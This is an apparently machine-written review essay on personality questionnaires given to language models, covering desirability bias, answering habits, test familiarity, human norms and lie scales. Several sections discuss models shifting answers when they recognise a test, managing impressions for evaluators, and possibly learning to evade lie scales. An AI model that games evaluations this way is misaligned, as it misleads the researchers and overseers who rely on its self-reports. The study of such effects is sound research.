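Salecha and colleagues clearly showed that the answers shifted in a favourable direction, and their single-item prompt that named the test gives some support to the idea that recognising the test caused the shift. They did not test whether the answers were accurate. *The Personality Trap* (2026), a study of personas written by language models, nevertheless cites their result as a sign that questionnaires partly measure desirable responding instead of stable traits. That conclusion depends on whether the answers were accurate, because a response bias is an influence on the answers other than the trait itself. An agreeable respondent who answers truthfully will also give a desirable answer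 to "is considerate and kind to almost everyone".

### Substance and style in people

Psychologists have argued about this problem in people for decades. Some think a high score on a desirability scale, such as Crowne and Marlowe's, means that respondents answer in a way that makes them look better than they are. Others think it mostly reflects good qualities that the respondents do have.

Self-reports alone cannot settle the dispute, so McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, compared 215 adults' descriptions of themselves with ratings by their spouses, then corrected the self-reports using scores from two desirability scales. The correction should have brought the self-reports closer to the spouses' ratings if the scales measured distortion, but in most cases it moved them further apart. Both scales were related to neuroticism, which makes sense if calm people deny worrying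 because they seldom worry. McCrae and Costa concluded that psychologists should question the widespread practice of correcting for desirability.

*Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss, 1996) reached a similar conclusion from a meta-analysis. Desirability scores were related to real differences in emotional stability and conscientiousness, and removing their influence from Big Five scores did not weaken the prediction of job performance. This shows that the correction does not help in choosing employees. It is weaker evidence that the removed part reflected real personality, since the desirability scales did not predict job performance either.

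The comparison with spouses also has a weakness, because people may want their partners to look good too, as Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues point out in *Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings* (2019). If both partners exaggerate, their ratings agree partly because they share the same error, and removing that error from one partner's answers lowers the agreement. In a new study of 70 couples, both partners completed Crowne and Marlowe's scale, and the results suggested that desirable responding affected the spouse ratings as well as the self-reports. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues add that the volunteers in 1983 answered anonymously and had no reason to distort their answers, as McCrae and Costa acknowledged. The 1983 result is therefore weak evidence about people with a job at stake.

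*Substance and style in socially desirable responding* found evidence for both views. Army officer trainees scored higher on desirability scales when they applied to their programme than they did three years later, which suggests they had presented themselves favourably to get in. But those who scored highest as applicants also tended to score highest later, and in another sample of 70 people, spouses' reports supported the scores.

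Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, judged the scales against behaviour instead of another person's opinion. They pooled 41 samples, of 8,980 people in total, who had filled in a desirability scale and played economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. They reasoned that high scorers should be less generous if the scales measure exaggeration, and more generous if they measure real virtue. The correlation between scores and generosity was close to zero, and they advise researchers to stop using the scales. But people can exaggerate their generosity and still be as generous as everyone else, so this result may fit the style view better than Lanz and colleagues allow.

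This research is mostly about whether people who describe themselves most favourably really have the good traits they report. The batch-size experiment raises a different problem, because the same model's scores changed with batch size. The model's actual character can explain that shift only if its answers to single items understate that character.

### What counts as an accurate answer

To show that answers moved away from the truth, researchers need to know the accurate answers. They could estimate these from the model's single-item answers, its base version, its behaviour in ordinary tasks, or a persona with known traits, but each of these has problems.

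GPT-4 may have answered single items noncommittally instead of candidly, since its scores were often close to the middle of the scale. That would weaken the case for using those answers as a baseline, which is that one item reveals little about the test. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Jelena Meyer, David Garcia and Dirk Wulff gave 56 post-trained models a 300-item IPIP questionnaire with each item in a fresh context. Many models tended to agree or to disagree regardless of what the item described, and their estimated traits clustered near the midpoint. Most of the 56 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models did this less, so the problem may have been smaller for GPT-4.

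Answers to items given one at a time can also be very consistent without being accurate. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras wrote 300 items about chatbot habits, such as adding disclaimers, and gave the models each item 30 times, in a fresh conversation each time. The models' scores hardly changed between runs, but they bore little relation to how people rated the same models' replies.

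A base model's lower score may be accurate for the base model and still be wrong for the assistant that developers make from it. If developers train a model to write patient replies, patience is a fact about the trained model, even if the base model scores lower on it. The base model is therefore not a more honest version of the assistant. Base models' answers are also noisier. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) repeated the questions and found that five of six trait scores varied significantly less after post-training.

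The most useful standard is the model's behaviour, because people usually want questionnaire scores to tell them how a model will act. *The Personality Illusion* compared scores with behaviour in 12 post-trained models. The models answered two questionnaires, the BFI and one about self-control, and did tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, they chose how many cards to turn over when a good card earned points and a bad one lost them. In another, they gave an opinion on a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. Changing sides counted as sycophancy. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that psychologists expect in people, where chance would give 50%.

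The items that Contreras wrote specifically for chatbots did little better than the Big Five, which suggests that the problem isn't simply that the Big Five are the wrong traits for chatbots. He had 151 people rate a sample of replies from 25 models on qualities such as caution and verbosity. The average correlation between these ratings and the models' self-reports was 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though its confidence interval included zero. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-reports poorly predicted the choices of 25 models, even in scenarios based on the questionnaire statements.

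Models' answers about a specific action can predict their behaviour better than their scores on broad traits. Even in people, broad traits predict particular actions weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for a specific task, such as how carefully they meant to turn over cards. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behaviour correlated at an average of 0.40 on three tasks, similar to results in people. Big Five scores had almost no relationship with behaviour. However, the models could see their stated intentions when they acted, so the questionnaire may have influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the agreement collapsed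 for sycophancy and survived only for some other behaviours.

These studies show that questionnaires poorly predict which models will act in a particular way, but not that models describe themselves too favourably. Suppose every model is considerate and scores between 4.5 and 4.7 on agreeableness. The small differences could be random, and the correlation with behaviour could be zero, even though every self-description is roughly right. To show exaggeration, researchers need to measure self-report and behaviour on the same scale, for example by comparing how often a model says it would give in to a user with how often it does.

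Behavioural tasks can have the same flaws as questionnaires. A model that prefers whichever gamble is labelled B will look cautious when B is the safe option and reckless when it is the risky one. Meyer and colleagues found that models' apparent consistency on risk tasks disappeared when the risky option had each label equally often.

When the prompt assigns a model a persona with specified traits, researchers know what the scores should be. Okada and colleagues used such personas to measure the effect of instructions to make a good impression. But this tests how accurately a model plays a role, and a model that does so accurately may not describe itself accurately.

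Personas can also change what a model says about itself with little effect on what it does. In *The Personality Illusion*, prompts that described an agreeable persona strongly increased self-reported agreeableness but had only a small, inconsistent effect on sycophancy. The persona implied which questionnaire answers to give, but not a known pattern of behaviour.

None of these standards shows that whole-questionnaire answers are less accurate than single-item answers. The shift does show that if GPT-4 has a stable level of neuroticism, something else influenced at least one of the scores, because that level cannot be both 2.87 and 2.02. That influence is a response bias, but it might have affected the single-item answers more than the whole-questionnaire answers. If GPT-4 has no stable level of neuroticism, "bias" is the wrong word, because there is no true level for either score to distort.

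Measuring models' behaviour in ordinary conversations could show whether single-item or whole-questionnaire scores describe it better. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

### Four explanations for the shift

There are at least four plausible explanations for why answers become more favourable, and more than one could be right. They make different predictions.

| Explanation | How it would produce the shift | Result that would support it over the others |
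|---|---|---|
| General answering habits | A longer prompt strengthens a preference for certain numbers or ends of the scale | Ratings of normal and reversed items move in the same direction |
| Imitating people who take tests | The model fills in a recognisable questionnaire as people usually do | Scores move towards typical human answers, even unflattering ones |
| Managing an impression | The model adjusts its answers to please an evaluator | Scores depend on who will apparently read the answers and what that reader values |
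| Reporting a trained character | More items make it clearer that the model should describe itself | A request for self-description that doesn't mention a test has the same effect, and the answers match the model's behaviour |

### General answering habits

Meyer and colleagues make a strong case that general answering habits account for most of the apparent personality differences between models. Their method compares a model's average rating of the normal items for a trait, *F*, with its average rating of the reversed items, *R*, before any reverse scoring. On a five-point scale, the estimates are:

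trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*)/2

habit = (*F* + *R*)/2 − 3

For example, a model that averages 4 both on items such as "I worry about things" and on items such as "I keep my cool" gets a neutral neuroticism score of 3 and a habit score of +1, because it tends to agree with both kinds of item. A model that averages 1.5 on the first kind and 4.5 on the second gets a neuroticism score of 1.5 and a habit score of 0.

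Among 20,993 people, those who rated a trait's normal items higher tended to rate its reversed items lower, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82. Among the 56 models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. If traits and answering habits are independent, habits account for (1 + *ρ*)/2 of the variation, where *ρ* is this correlation. That share is 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

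The same habits can make a questionnaire look reliable. Across 29 personality and risk measures, models' answers were much less consistent on measures with more reversed items (*r* = −0.95). On measures with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On fully balanced measures, consistency fell to about zero.

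This is a serious objection to ranking models by personality, but it does not explain the desirability shift. A model that describes itself more favourably agrees more with some items and less with others, so the change appears in its trait score and not its habit score. Meyer and colleagues make this point, and they also found that some models have a habit of agreeing and others of disagreeing. Salecha and colleagues had already shown, using reversed items, that a habit of agreeing could not explain the whole shift.

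The percentages also describe differences between models, so they would not change if every model became more favourable by the same amount. Even a large desirability shift could therefore go undetected in this analysis.

### Imitating people who take tests

The text that models learn from probably includes completed questionnaires, in which people tend to describe themselves favourably. Twenty items in a row look much more like a questionnaire than one item does, so a model might give more favourable answers only because such answers usually follow questionnaire items in that text. This explanation is attractive because it doesn't require the model to have a view of itself or care what an evaluator thinks.

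This account fits O'Malley's health questionnaires better than GPT-4's personality scores, because GPT-4's neuroticism score moved away from the human average. But GPT-4 might have been imitating people who have more reason to look good, such as job applicants.

Post-trained models also answer differently as themselves than as a person. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models to rate their agreement with statements about distress, loss of control and personal flaws. On a scale converted to run from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the quarter of models that claimed the least distress averaged 0.19 when they answered as themselves and 0.47 when they simulated a human. If those models had been imitating a typical person when they answered as themselves, the two scores should have been about the same.

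Crowne and Marlowe's items would be a good test of whether a model is imitating typical respondents or favouring answers that make it look good, because they include faults that people disapprove of but commonly have. A model that imitates typical respondents should agree that it likes to gossip at times, and be more likely to agree once it recognises the questionnaire, while one that favours flattering answers should disagree. Base models would also be worth testing, because imitation needs no assistant training, so if it causes the shift, they should shift too.

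### Managing an impression

The best evidence for impression management is that GPT-4's answers changed when a single-item prompt named the test. Models can also manage impressions when instructed to. They give more desirable answers when a prompt tells them to, and some can choose the answers that produce a particular score. Post-training rewards replies that raters like, so models may plausibly learn to please anyone who seems to be evaluating them.

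Researchers could test whether the audience matters, and not just recognition of the test, by naming the test in every prompt and changing only who will read the results. If a model is managing an impression, its agreeableness score should fall when the reader is hiring a ruthless negotiator and rise when the reader is hiring a nurse. Its scores should also become less favourable when the prompt says that nobody will read them.

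Even this would leave some doubt, because a model might take the mention of a ruthless negotiator as an instruction to play one, or it might imitate how human applicants answer. A change in scores also wouldn't show that the model is holding back a more accurate answer.

### Reporting a trained character

Developers train models to be helpful, considerate and even-tempered. The shift may reflect that character, which a full questionnaire would bring out more clearly than a single item. This explanation is the closest equivalent of the substance view, and there is good evidence that post-training changes how models describe themselves.

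Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, which introduced TRAIT, a test with 8,000 multiple-choice items. Each item describes a situation and offers four courses of action, two of them typical of a high scorer, instead of asking directly whether a model is, for example, sociable. Lee and colleagues compared three stages of one 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, the model after training on example replies (supervised tuning), and the model after further training on comparisons between better and worse replies (preference tuning).

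| Trait | Change after supervised tuning (points out of 100) | Further change after preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +22.9 | +0.6 |
| Conscientiousness | +10.4 | −0.8 |
| Extraversion | −22.9 | +1.6 |
| Neuroticism | −16.5 | +2.7 |
| Openness | −8.2 | −0.1 |

Nearly all the change came from supervised tuning. TRAIT measures eight traits, including three undesirable ones such as psychopathy, and the example replies used for supervised tuning leaned in the same direction as the change on seven of the eight. The comparison data used for preference tuning were almost evenly balanced between high and low levels of each trait. Preference tuning on less balanced data might have had a larger effect, so the result does not show that supervised tuning always causes most of the change.

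People regard high extraversion and openness as desirable, so the fall in both suggests that post-training taught this model to act like a careful assistant instead of pushing every trait in the favourable direction. GPT-4's shift was different, with both traits rising. If the shift reveals a trained character, the traits that change with batch size should be the ones that post-training changed in that model. Researchers could check this in any open model with a base version.

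*The Personality Illusion* compared six pairs of base and post-trained models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The post-trained versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, with no significant difference in extraversion or conscientiousness. The paper reports differences of about 1.5 standard deviations for openness, 0.5 for agreeableness and 1 for neuroticism. These figures seem to come from logistic regression coefficients (1.48, 0.74 and −1.20), which measure how well each trait distinguishes the two kinds of model, not how far the average score moved. The directions of the differences are therefore more trustworthy than their sizes. Openness rose in this comparison but fell on TRAIT, perhaps because models describe themselves on the BFI but choose what to do on TRAIT. The two comparisons also used different models.

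In the largest comparison, Plisiecki and colleagues tested 67 pairs of models from 11 organisations. Their questionnaire has one scale for warmth, positive feelings, absorption and a sense of meaning, and another for distress, flaws and ambitions such as gaining power. The warmth score rose after post-training in 62 of the 67 pairs. The average increase was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

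Remembered wording is unlikely to explain the models' self-descriptions. Before the comparison, Plisiecki and colleagues gave 41 models three versions of the questionnaire that shared no text. One used published items, another paraphrased them, and the third used different examples of the same qualities. Across versions, scores on the same scale had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.27 for scores on different scales.

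The comparison between base and post-trained models combines the effect of training with the effect of the format, because the base models could answer only with numbers on the scale, while the post-trained models received ordinary chat prompts. Only four of the scales' 24 items are reversed, so the scores could also reflect the answering habits that Meyer and colleagues describe. However, a general increase in agreement is unlikely to explain most of the increase in warmth, because it should also have raised the distress scores, which rose by an average of only 0.04.

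### Whether self-descriptions report anything

If a model describes itself as warm after post-training, that answer is accurate only if the model also acts warmly. Contreras suggests that post-training may shape how models describe themselves without making their behaviour match. Song and colleagues found that, after post-training, models' questionnaire profiles did not agree more closely with the replies they were likely to write. In four pairs of models, the average correlation between the two barely changed for values, from 0.32 to 0.34, and fell from 0.53 to 0.28 for the Big Five.

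*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason for the mismatch. The researchers tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. This let them apply the same change while the model filled in a questionnaire and while it performed a risk-taking task.

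Patterns based on descriptions of risk-taking people or broad personality profiles changed self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none of 40. Patterns based on the model's own risky and cautious choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had weak and inconsistent effects on self-reports. If a single disposition controlled both self-reports and behaviour, a pattern that captured it should have changed both.

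However, the patterns from the models' own choices may not have captured a general disposition. They kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers moved them from one risk task to the other, so there was little reason to expect them to change general statements about risk. The experiment is better evidence that a model's description of a trait can differ from how it acts than that self-reports are always wrong. It also covered only risk-taking in small models.

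### Desirable responding by proxy

Plisiecki and colleagues combine impression management and trained character in their explanation. They argue that developers train models to claim a warm inner life and to avoid claiming distress or other states that might seem unsafe. They call this suppression socially desirable responding "by proxy", because the people who prepared the training data, rather than the model, manage the impression.

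The idea grew out of an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, in which 50 models answered 45 questionnaires one item at a time. A single dimension explained 47.1% of the variation in the questionnaire scores. It ran from models that agreed more with statements about inner experience to models that agreed more with socially desirable statements. But six properties of the items, including their relation to inner experience and their social desirability, explained only 22.1% of the differences in how strongly items were related to the dimension. The researchers suggested post-training as a cause but did not test it.

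The later comparison of base and post-trained models only partly supports the idea that developers suppress claims of distress. One Qwen model's distress score fell from 0.47 to 0.08 after post-training, but another model's rose by 0.41, and the average hardly changed. Larger post-trained models tended to claim less distress (*r* = −0.42), while size and distress were almost unrelated in base models (*r* = 0.11). The researchers had not predicted this pattern and say it needs confirmation in new models. Even base models attributed slightly more distress to a simulated person than to themselves, so post-training did not create all of that difference.

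That difference alone isn't evidence of concealment, because a calm person would also say that a typical human feels more distress than they do. To decide whether a model's denial is a bias, researchers would need to know what its developers changed, since the questionnaire score could be the same whether they changed only the model's answers or also its behavior. If they trained the model to deny being easily upset but it still writes panicked replies when a task goes wrong, the denial is inaccurate and "by proxy" is a good description. If they also trained it to stay composed, the denial is a fair description of how it behaves.

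## How the assumption of an unprepared respondent fails for models

Even a model that describes itself fairly may know far more about a published questionnaire than psychologists expect of a respondent. A respondent is test-naive if they have not studied the test, its scoring key or its expected results. Most people who fill in a personality questionnaire are test-naive, so studies rarely mention it. Assuming that a respondent is test-naive involves four separate assumptions, each of which supports a different conclusion about a score.

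| Assumption about the respondent | What it lets a tester conclude |
|---|---|
| Has not studied the items or the scoring key | Answers to related items agree because of the trait |
| Does not know the expected results | A result that matches earlier studies helps to confirm them |
| Is about as familiar with the test as the people who supplied the norms | A score above the human average means more of the trait than an average person has |
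| Does not know which items are there to catch false answers | A normal score on those items means that the other answers are probably candid |

### Studying the items and the key

Publishers protect some questionnaires. Only qualified professionals can buy the MMPI, and the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint publication of three American professional associations, makes test users responsible for keeping the materials secure. The IPIP items are in the public domain and have no such protection, so researchers who use them rely on few people having a reason to look up a scoring key.

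Familiarity with a test can raise people's scores on it. In 2014, Jesse Chandler, Pam Mueller and Gabriele Paolacci examined 16,408 submissions to studies on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and found that the busiest 10% of workers had made 41% of them. Many workers already knew the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Experienced workers did better than others on the original puzzles but not on new ones of the same kind, which suggests that they remembered the answers.

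Personality items have no correct answers, but a respondent can learn from the scoring key which items measure the same trait and which are reverse-scored, and use this to answer consistently. Many models can do the same, either by remembering the key or by inferring it from the items. Agreement between their answers to related items is then weaker evidence that a trait produced them.

Psychologists usually measure that agreement with Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with equal variances and an average correlation of *r* between them, it is

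α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Suppose a questionnaire has ten extraversion items. People judge each item partly on its own, since someone can love parties and hate giving speeches. If the average correlation between items is 0.3, Cronbach's alpha is 3/3.7, or 0.81. Now suppose respondents recognise what all ten items measure, decide how extraverted they are, and answer every item to match. The average correlation might rise to 0.8, which would make alpha 8/8.2, or 0.98.

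Psychologists also use alpha to estimate a score's margin of error. The standard error is the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − α), so it falls from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.16. The score looks almost three times as precise, but the ten answers now contain little more information than a single overall judgement, and if that judgement is wrong, all ten are wrong.

*The Personality Trap* may contain an example of this failure. Five models wrote personas based on completed copies of the EPQR-A, a yes-or-no questionnaire with six items per scale, and then answered it as those personas. Alpha for extraversion was between 0.91 and 1.00, compared with about 0.74 to 0.84 in the student samples for which psychologists developed the questionnaire. Random answers with the same averages had an alpha of 0.03. The paper concludes that the models embodied coherent personalities.

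GPT-4o seems to have used a simpler process, treating each persona as either an extravert or an introvert and answering all six items accordingly. Its personas averaged 2.16 out of 6 for extraversion, with a standard deviation of 2.85. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is √(2.16 × 3.84), or 2.88, so nearly every persona must have scored close to 0 or 6. The persona descriptions also closely echoed some of the items, which made it easy to answer this way.

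A habit of saying yes can't explain the result, because the scale includes reversed items, such as one about keeping in the background on social occasions. Meyer and colleagues found that balanced scales remove the inflated reliability that such habits cause. But balancing doesn't help when a respondent recognises the trait and reverses its answers correctly, as the personas' answers show.

### Knowing the expected results

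Researchers usually hide their hypothesis from participants until the study is over, because if participants guess it and act on it, their behaviour is poor evidence that it is true. In a classic 1962 paper, Martin Orne argued that people in an experiment want it to succeed, so they look for clues about its purpose, which he called demand characteristics, and behave accordingly. He had found participants so cooperative that some added up random numbers for hours, even when told to tear up every finished sheet.

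A model may not have to guess, since its training data can include published results, some of them about earlier models. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and finds a common profile of high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism, with mixed results for extraversion. GPT-5's scores fit that profile well, including its unremarkable extraversion. The match could mean that developers keep giving models a similar character. But GPT-5's training data may also have included papers that report the profile, so its scores confirm the profile less strongly than a new sample of people would confirm a finding about people.

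There is no direct evidence that models copy published profiles. A model trained after 2024 may also have learned of the finding that language models answer more favourably when they recognise a personality test. That knowledge could strengthen or weaken this desirability shift, so repeating the original experiment on a current model would not be a fully independent test.

### Comparing models with human norms

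Norms are the scores of a reference group, which testers use to interpret an individual's score. The MMPI-2 converts a raw score *x* into a T-score,

T = 50 + 10(*x* − *μ*)/*σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the reference group's average and standard deviation. The average person therefore scores 50, and a person one standard deviation above average scores 60.

This comparison is fair only if the respondent and the reference group are about equally familiar with the test. In a 2007 meta-analysis, John Hausknecht and colleagues found that people who retook a cognitive ability test scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher the second time. Comparing their second scores with norms from first-time test takers would overstate their ability. Testers therefore use alternative versions or make people wait before retaking the test.

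Many models have probably seen the scoring keys for personality questionnaires, unlike most of the people whose answers set the norms. Nobody has measured how much this changes the models' scores, so researchers can't correct for it.

A study of GPT-3.5 illustrates the risks of applying human norms to models. Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gave it the 567 true-or-false items of the MMPI-2 and asked it to pretend that it was not an AI. The scoring requires a sex, so Speed entered the model as a man born in 2001. The model scored 96 on the schizophrenia scale, 4.6 standard deviations above the human average, and 83 on the paranoia scale. Speed concluded that the profile, if valid, showed significant psychopathology.

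GPT-3.5's profile probably wasn't valid. The model answered "true" to 77% of the items and scored 120 on a scale that detects indiscriminate "true" answers, where a score above 80 normally invalidates the results. Speed recognised the problem but interpreted the profile anyway, because other scales suggested that the answers were not random. However, a strong preference for "true" makes the scores meaningless even though it isn't random.

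Comparisons with people also require measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same level of a trait should give the same answers on average. The available evidence is against invariance. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that models' answers did not reproduce the five separate factors found in people. Zierahn and colleagues found in *Personality Without Persons?* that four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable across 244 models, with correlations of at least 0.92. They also judged that the human items did not describe models adequately, although items adapted for models could. A model's agreeableness score therefore can't be converted to a human percentile, even if the model has never seen the questionnaire.

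Norms based on models' answers avoid comparing models with people. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) gave the MMPI-2 to 41 models answering as short fictional personas and set the average score at 50. The reference group included personas deliberately made depressed, angry or unusually cheerful, so a score of 50 does not represent an ordinary model under ordinary conditions.

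Model norms also do not remove differences in familiarity between models. GPT-5, for example, had memorized far more of the BFI-44 than GPT-5 nano had. If memorization affects answers, it may account for part of the difference between two models' scores. Familiarity may also vary between questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues found that general answering habits distorted models' scores more on measures of risk-taking (0.51 on average) than on measures of personality (0.30). They suggest that this is because training data contains more about personality tests, but they did not test this explanation.

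### Items that catch false answers

Some questionnaire items check whether answers to the others are reliable. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks whether someone's being good at maths is relevant to judging right and wrong. Anyone who calls it highly relevant is probably not reading carefully, and the published questionnaire explains that the item is there to catch this. Lie scales, including the MMPI's, are meant to identify people who deny faults that nearly everyone has. The MMPI also has scales for inconsistent answers and for answering "true" too often.

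People can evade these checks if they know about them. In 1993, Richard Rogers, Michael Bagby and Debra Chakraborty asked people to fake schizophrenia on the MMPI-2. About a third of those who had learned how the test detects faking were not caught. In 1995, Ruth Baer, Martha Wetter and David Berry found that information about the validity scales also helped people who wanted to look healthier than they were. These checks have never been completely secret. In a 1995 survey by Wetter and Susan Corrigan, almost half the lawyers thought that clients should usually learn about validity scales before a psychological assessment.

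Han and colleagues did not include a lie scale in their tests of familiarity, so nobody knows how well models remember the scoring keys to these scales. Models can tell which answers sound good. The two models that rated items for Okada and colleagues agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.993. To evade a lie scale, a model would also have to recognise that the best-sounding answer counts against it.

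A lie scale would have another problem with models even if they had never seen it, because a chatbot that denies gossiping about its neighbours or arriving late for appointments is telling the truth. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, removed 17 of Crowne and Marlowe's 33 items because they describe emotions, thoughts or real-world interactions that don't apply to models. The human norms for the full scale don't apply to the remaining 16 items.

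### What these scales have found in models

Speed gave GPT-3.5 several scales of this kind between June and July 2023. One was the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR), which measures Paulhus's two tendencies, self-deception and impression management. Researchers sometimes use it to correct people's other scores. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), for example, used it to correct people's answers to a questionnaire about their own lying.

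GPT-3.5 scored above the human average on the BIDR's impression-management scale and below it on the self-deception scale. This fits a model that presents itself favourably, but the scores varied from session to session and did not follow the model's other answers. On June 9, GPT-3.5 gave its most favourable Big Five answers, yet its impression-management score was not especially high. A correction based on the BIDR would therefore have barely changed the scores that seemed most in need of correction.

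Three days later, GPT-3.5 got the lowest possible score on the MMPI-2's lie scale, a score that normally means the respondent admits to all the common faults the scale asks about. The model therefore looked unusually frank on this test, although it had looked concerned with its image on the other.

The format explains part of this contradiction. All 15 items on the lie scale count only if the respondent answers "false", so a preference for "true" lowers the score. But if GPT-3.5 had answered "true" to each item with 77% probability, it would still have denied three or four of the faults on average. It may have admitted to more faults than this preference predicts because Speed had asked it to pretend to be human, and people do have these faults. When a model plays a person, a lie scale may measure how realistically it does so.

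Speed also tried an overclaiming test, which asks respondents whether they are familiar with various terms, some of them invented. People who want to seem knowledgeable claim to recognise invented terms such as "choraline". GPT-3.5 got a perfect score twice, and Speed dropped the test. The model may have had a good enough vocabulary to spot the invented words, or it may have seen them in published descriptions of the test. Speed considered contamination a minor concern because many of the measures were hard to find, but the battery also included the widely published Big Five Inventory.

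Lie scores can also be so high that they stop distinguishing between respondents. *The Personality Trap* based its personas on questionnaires that GPT-4o had answered as 826 simulated students, who averaged 5.89 out of 6 on the lie scale. When the five models answered as the new personas, four of them averaged between 5.90 and 5.94. Much of that agreement came from the personas' descriptions, which included claims such as always practising what they preach. The original high score came from how GPT-4o portrayed students, and a group of real students would be very unlikely to produce it.

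The table uses scores from *MindShift* to compare base and post-trained models. L is the lie scale, K is a subtler scale of defensiveness, and 50 is the average for the reference group of models.

| Model | L, base → post-trained | K, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38 → 54 | 39 → 52 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 46 → 62 | 46 → 62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54 → 67 | 51 → 64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 → 52 | 39 → 54 |
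| Llama 3.1 70B | 51 → 58 | 50 → 57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54 → 57 | 53 → 58 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66 → 59 | 62 → 58 |
| Gemma 7B | 51 → 42 | 47 → 42 |
| Falcon 7B | 54 → 38 | 48 → 36 |

Both scores rose after post-training in six pairs and fell in three. Nearly all the items on both scales count when the answer is "false", so a model that says "true" less often will score higher even if post-training hasn't taught it to deny faults. Conversely, the post-trained version of Falcon 7B answered "true" 96% of the time and got the lowest scores in the table.

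Vasiliuk and colleagues chose the MMPI partly because respondents can't easily tell what its items are for. This is a reasonable argument about people, but models may have read descriptions of the MMPI, and the prompt contained the words "my test result". They also found that models with higher K scores wrote longer answers to general-knowledge and reasoning questions, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.81 on two question sets. In people, K indicates reluctance to admit psychological problems. Such reluctance would not obviously make a quiz answer longer, so the scale may measure something different in models.

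Malberg and colleagues came closest to repeating Paulhus's comparison of anonymous and public answers. They asked 20 models whether the remaining Crowne and Marlowe statements were true of them, telling them in one prompt that the answer would stay confidential and in another that it would be public and traceable to the model. On an index from −1 to 1, where positive values mean more desirable answers in public, GPT-4o scored 0.09, a small effect. Social desirability was among the weaker of the 30 biases in the study. However, the index can't distinguish a model that gives flattering answers under both conditions from one that is candid under both, because both score 0.

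The MMPI's checks for inconsistent or indiscriminate answers seem to work on models, because careless answers can be detected whether or not the respondent has read about the checks. The checks identified the preference for "true" in GPT-3.5 and Falcon, and Vasiliuk and colleagues found that models with very inconsistent answers also had unreliable scores on the other scales.

A lie score is much harder to interpret. A high score could mean that a model exaggerates its virtues or that it really lacks the faults it denies. A low score could mean that it answers frankly, imitates a person, tends to answer "true", or has learned how to avoid suspicion. Lie scales can still show that a model's answers change between two conditions, but a normal score doesn't show that the rest of its answers are candid. None of these studies included today's leading models, which may be more familiar with the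 scales.

### Whether people are so different

Human respondents aren't completely naive either. Most can see that "Make friends easily" is about sociability, and anyone can take a Big Five test online and read an explanation of the results. Psychology students, who supply much of the data for personality research, learn about the five traits in lectures. Questionnaires are still useful, which suggests that they don't require respondents to know nothing about the test.

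The best evidence for this view comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In 2018, Michał Białek and Gordon Pennycook pooled six studies with about 2,500 participants. People who had seen the puzzles before scored higher, as Chandler and colleagues would have predicted. But previous exposure did not significantly weaken the test's ability to predict any of 17 other measures, including numeracy and religious belief. A test's scores can therefore be too high and still show how people differ.

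This can happen because correlations depend on differences between respondents. If familiarity raises everyone's score by the same amount, it changes no correlation at all. If the effect varies from one respondent to another and is unrelated to the trait, the correlation between the score and the trait is

σ*T* / √(σ*T*² + σ*F*²),

where σ*T* is the spread of the trait and σ*F* is the spread of the effect of familiarity. Suppose σ*F* is 0.3 and people's traits have a spread of 1. The correlation is then 0.96, so familiarity does little harm. If the traits of the models in a comparison have a spread of only 0.3, the same effect lowers the correlation to 0.71.

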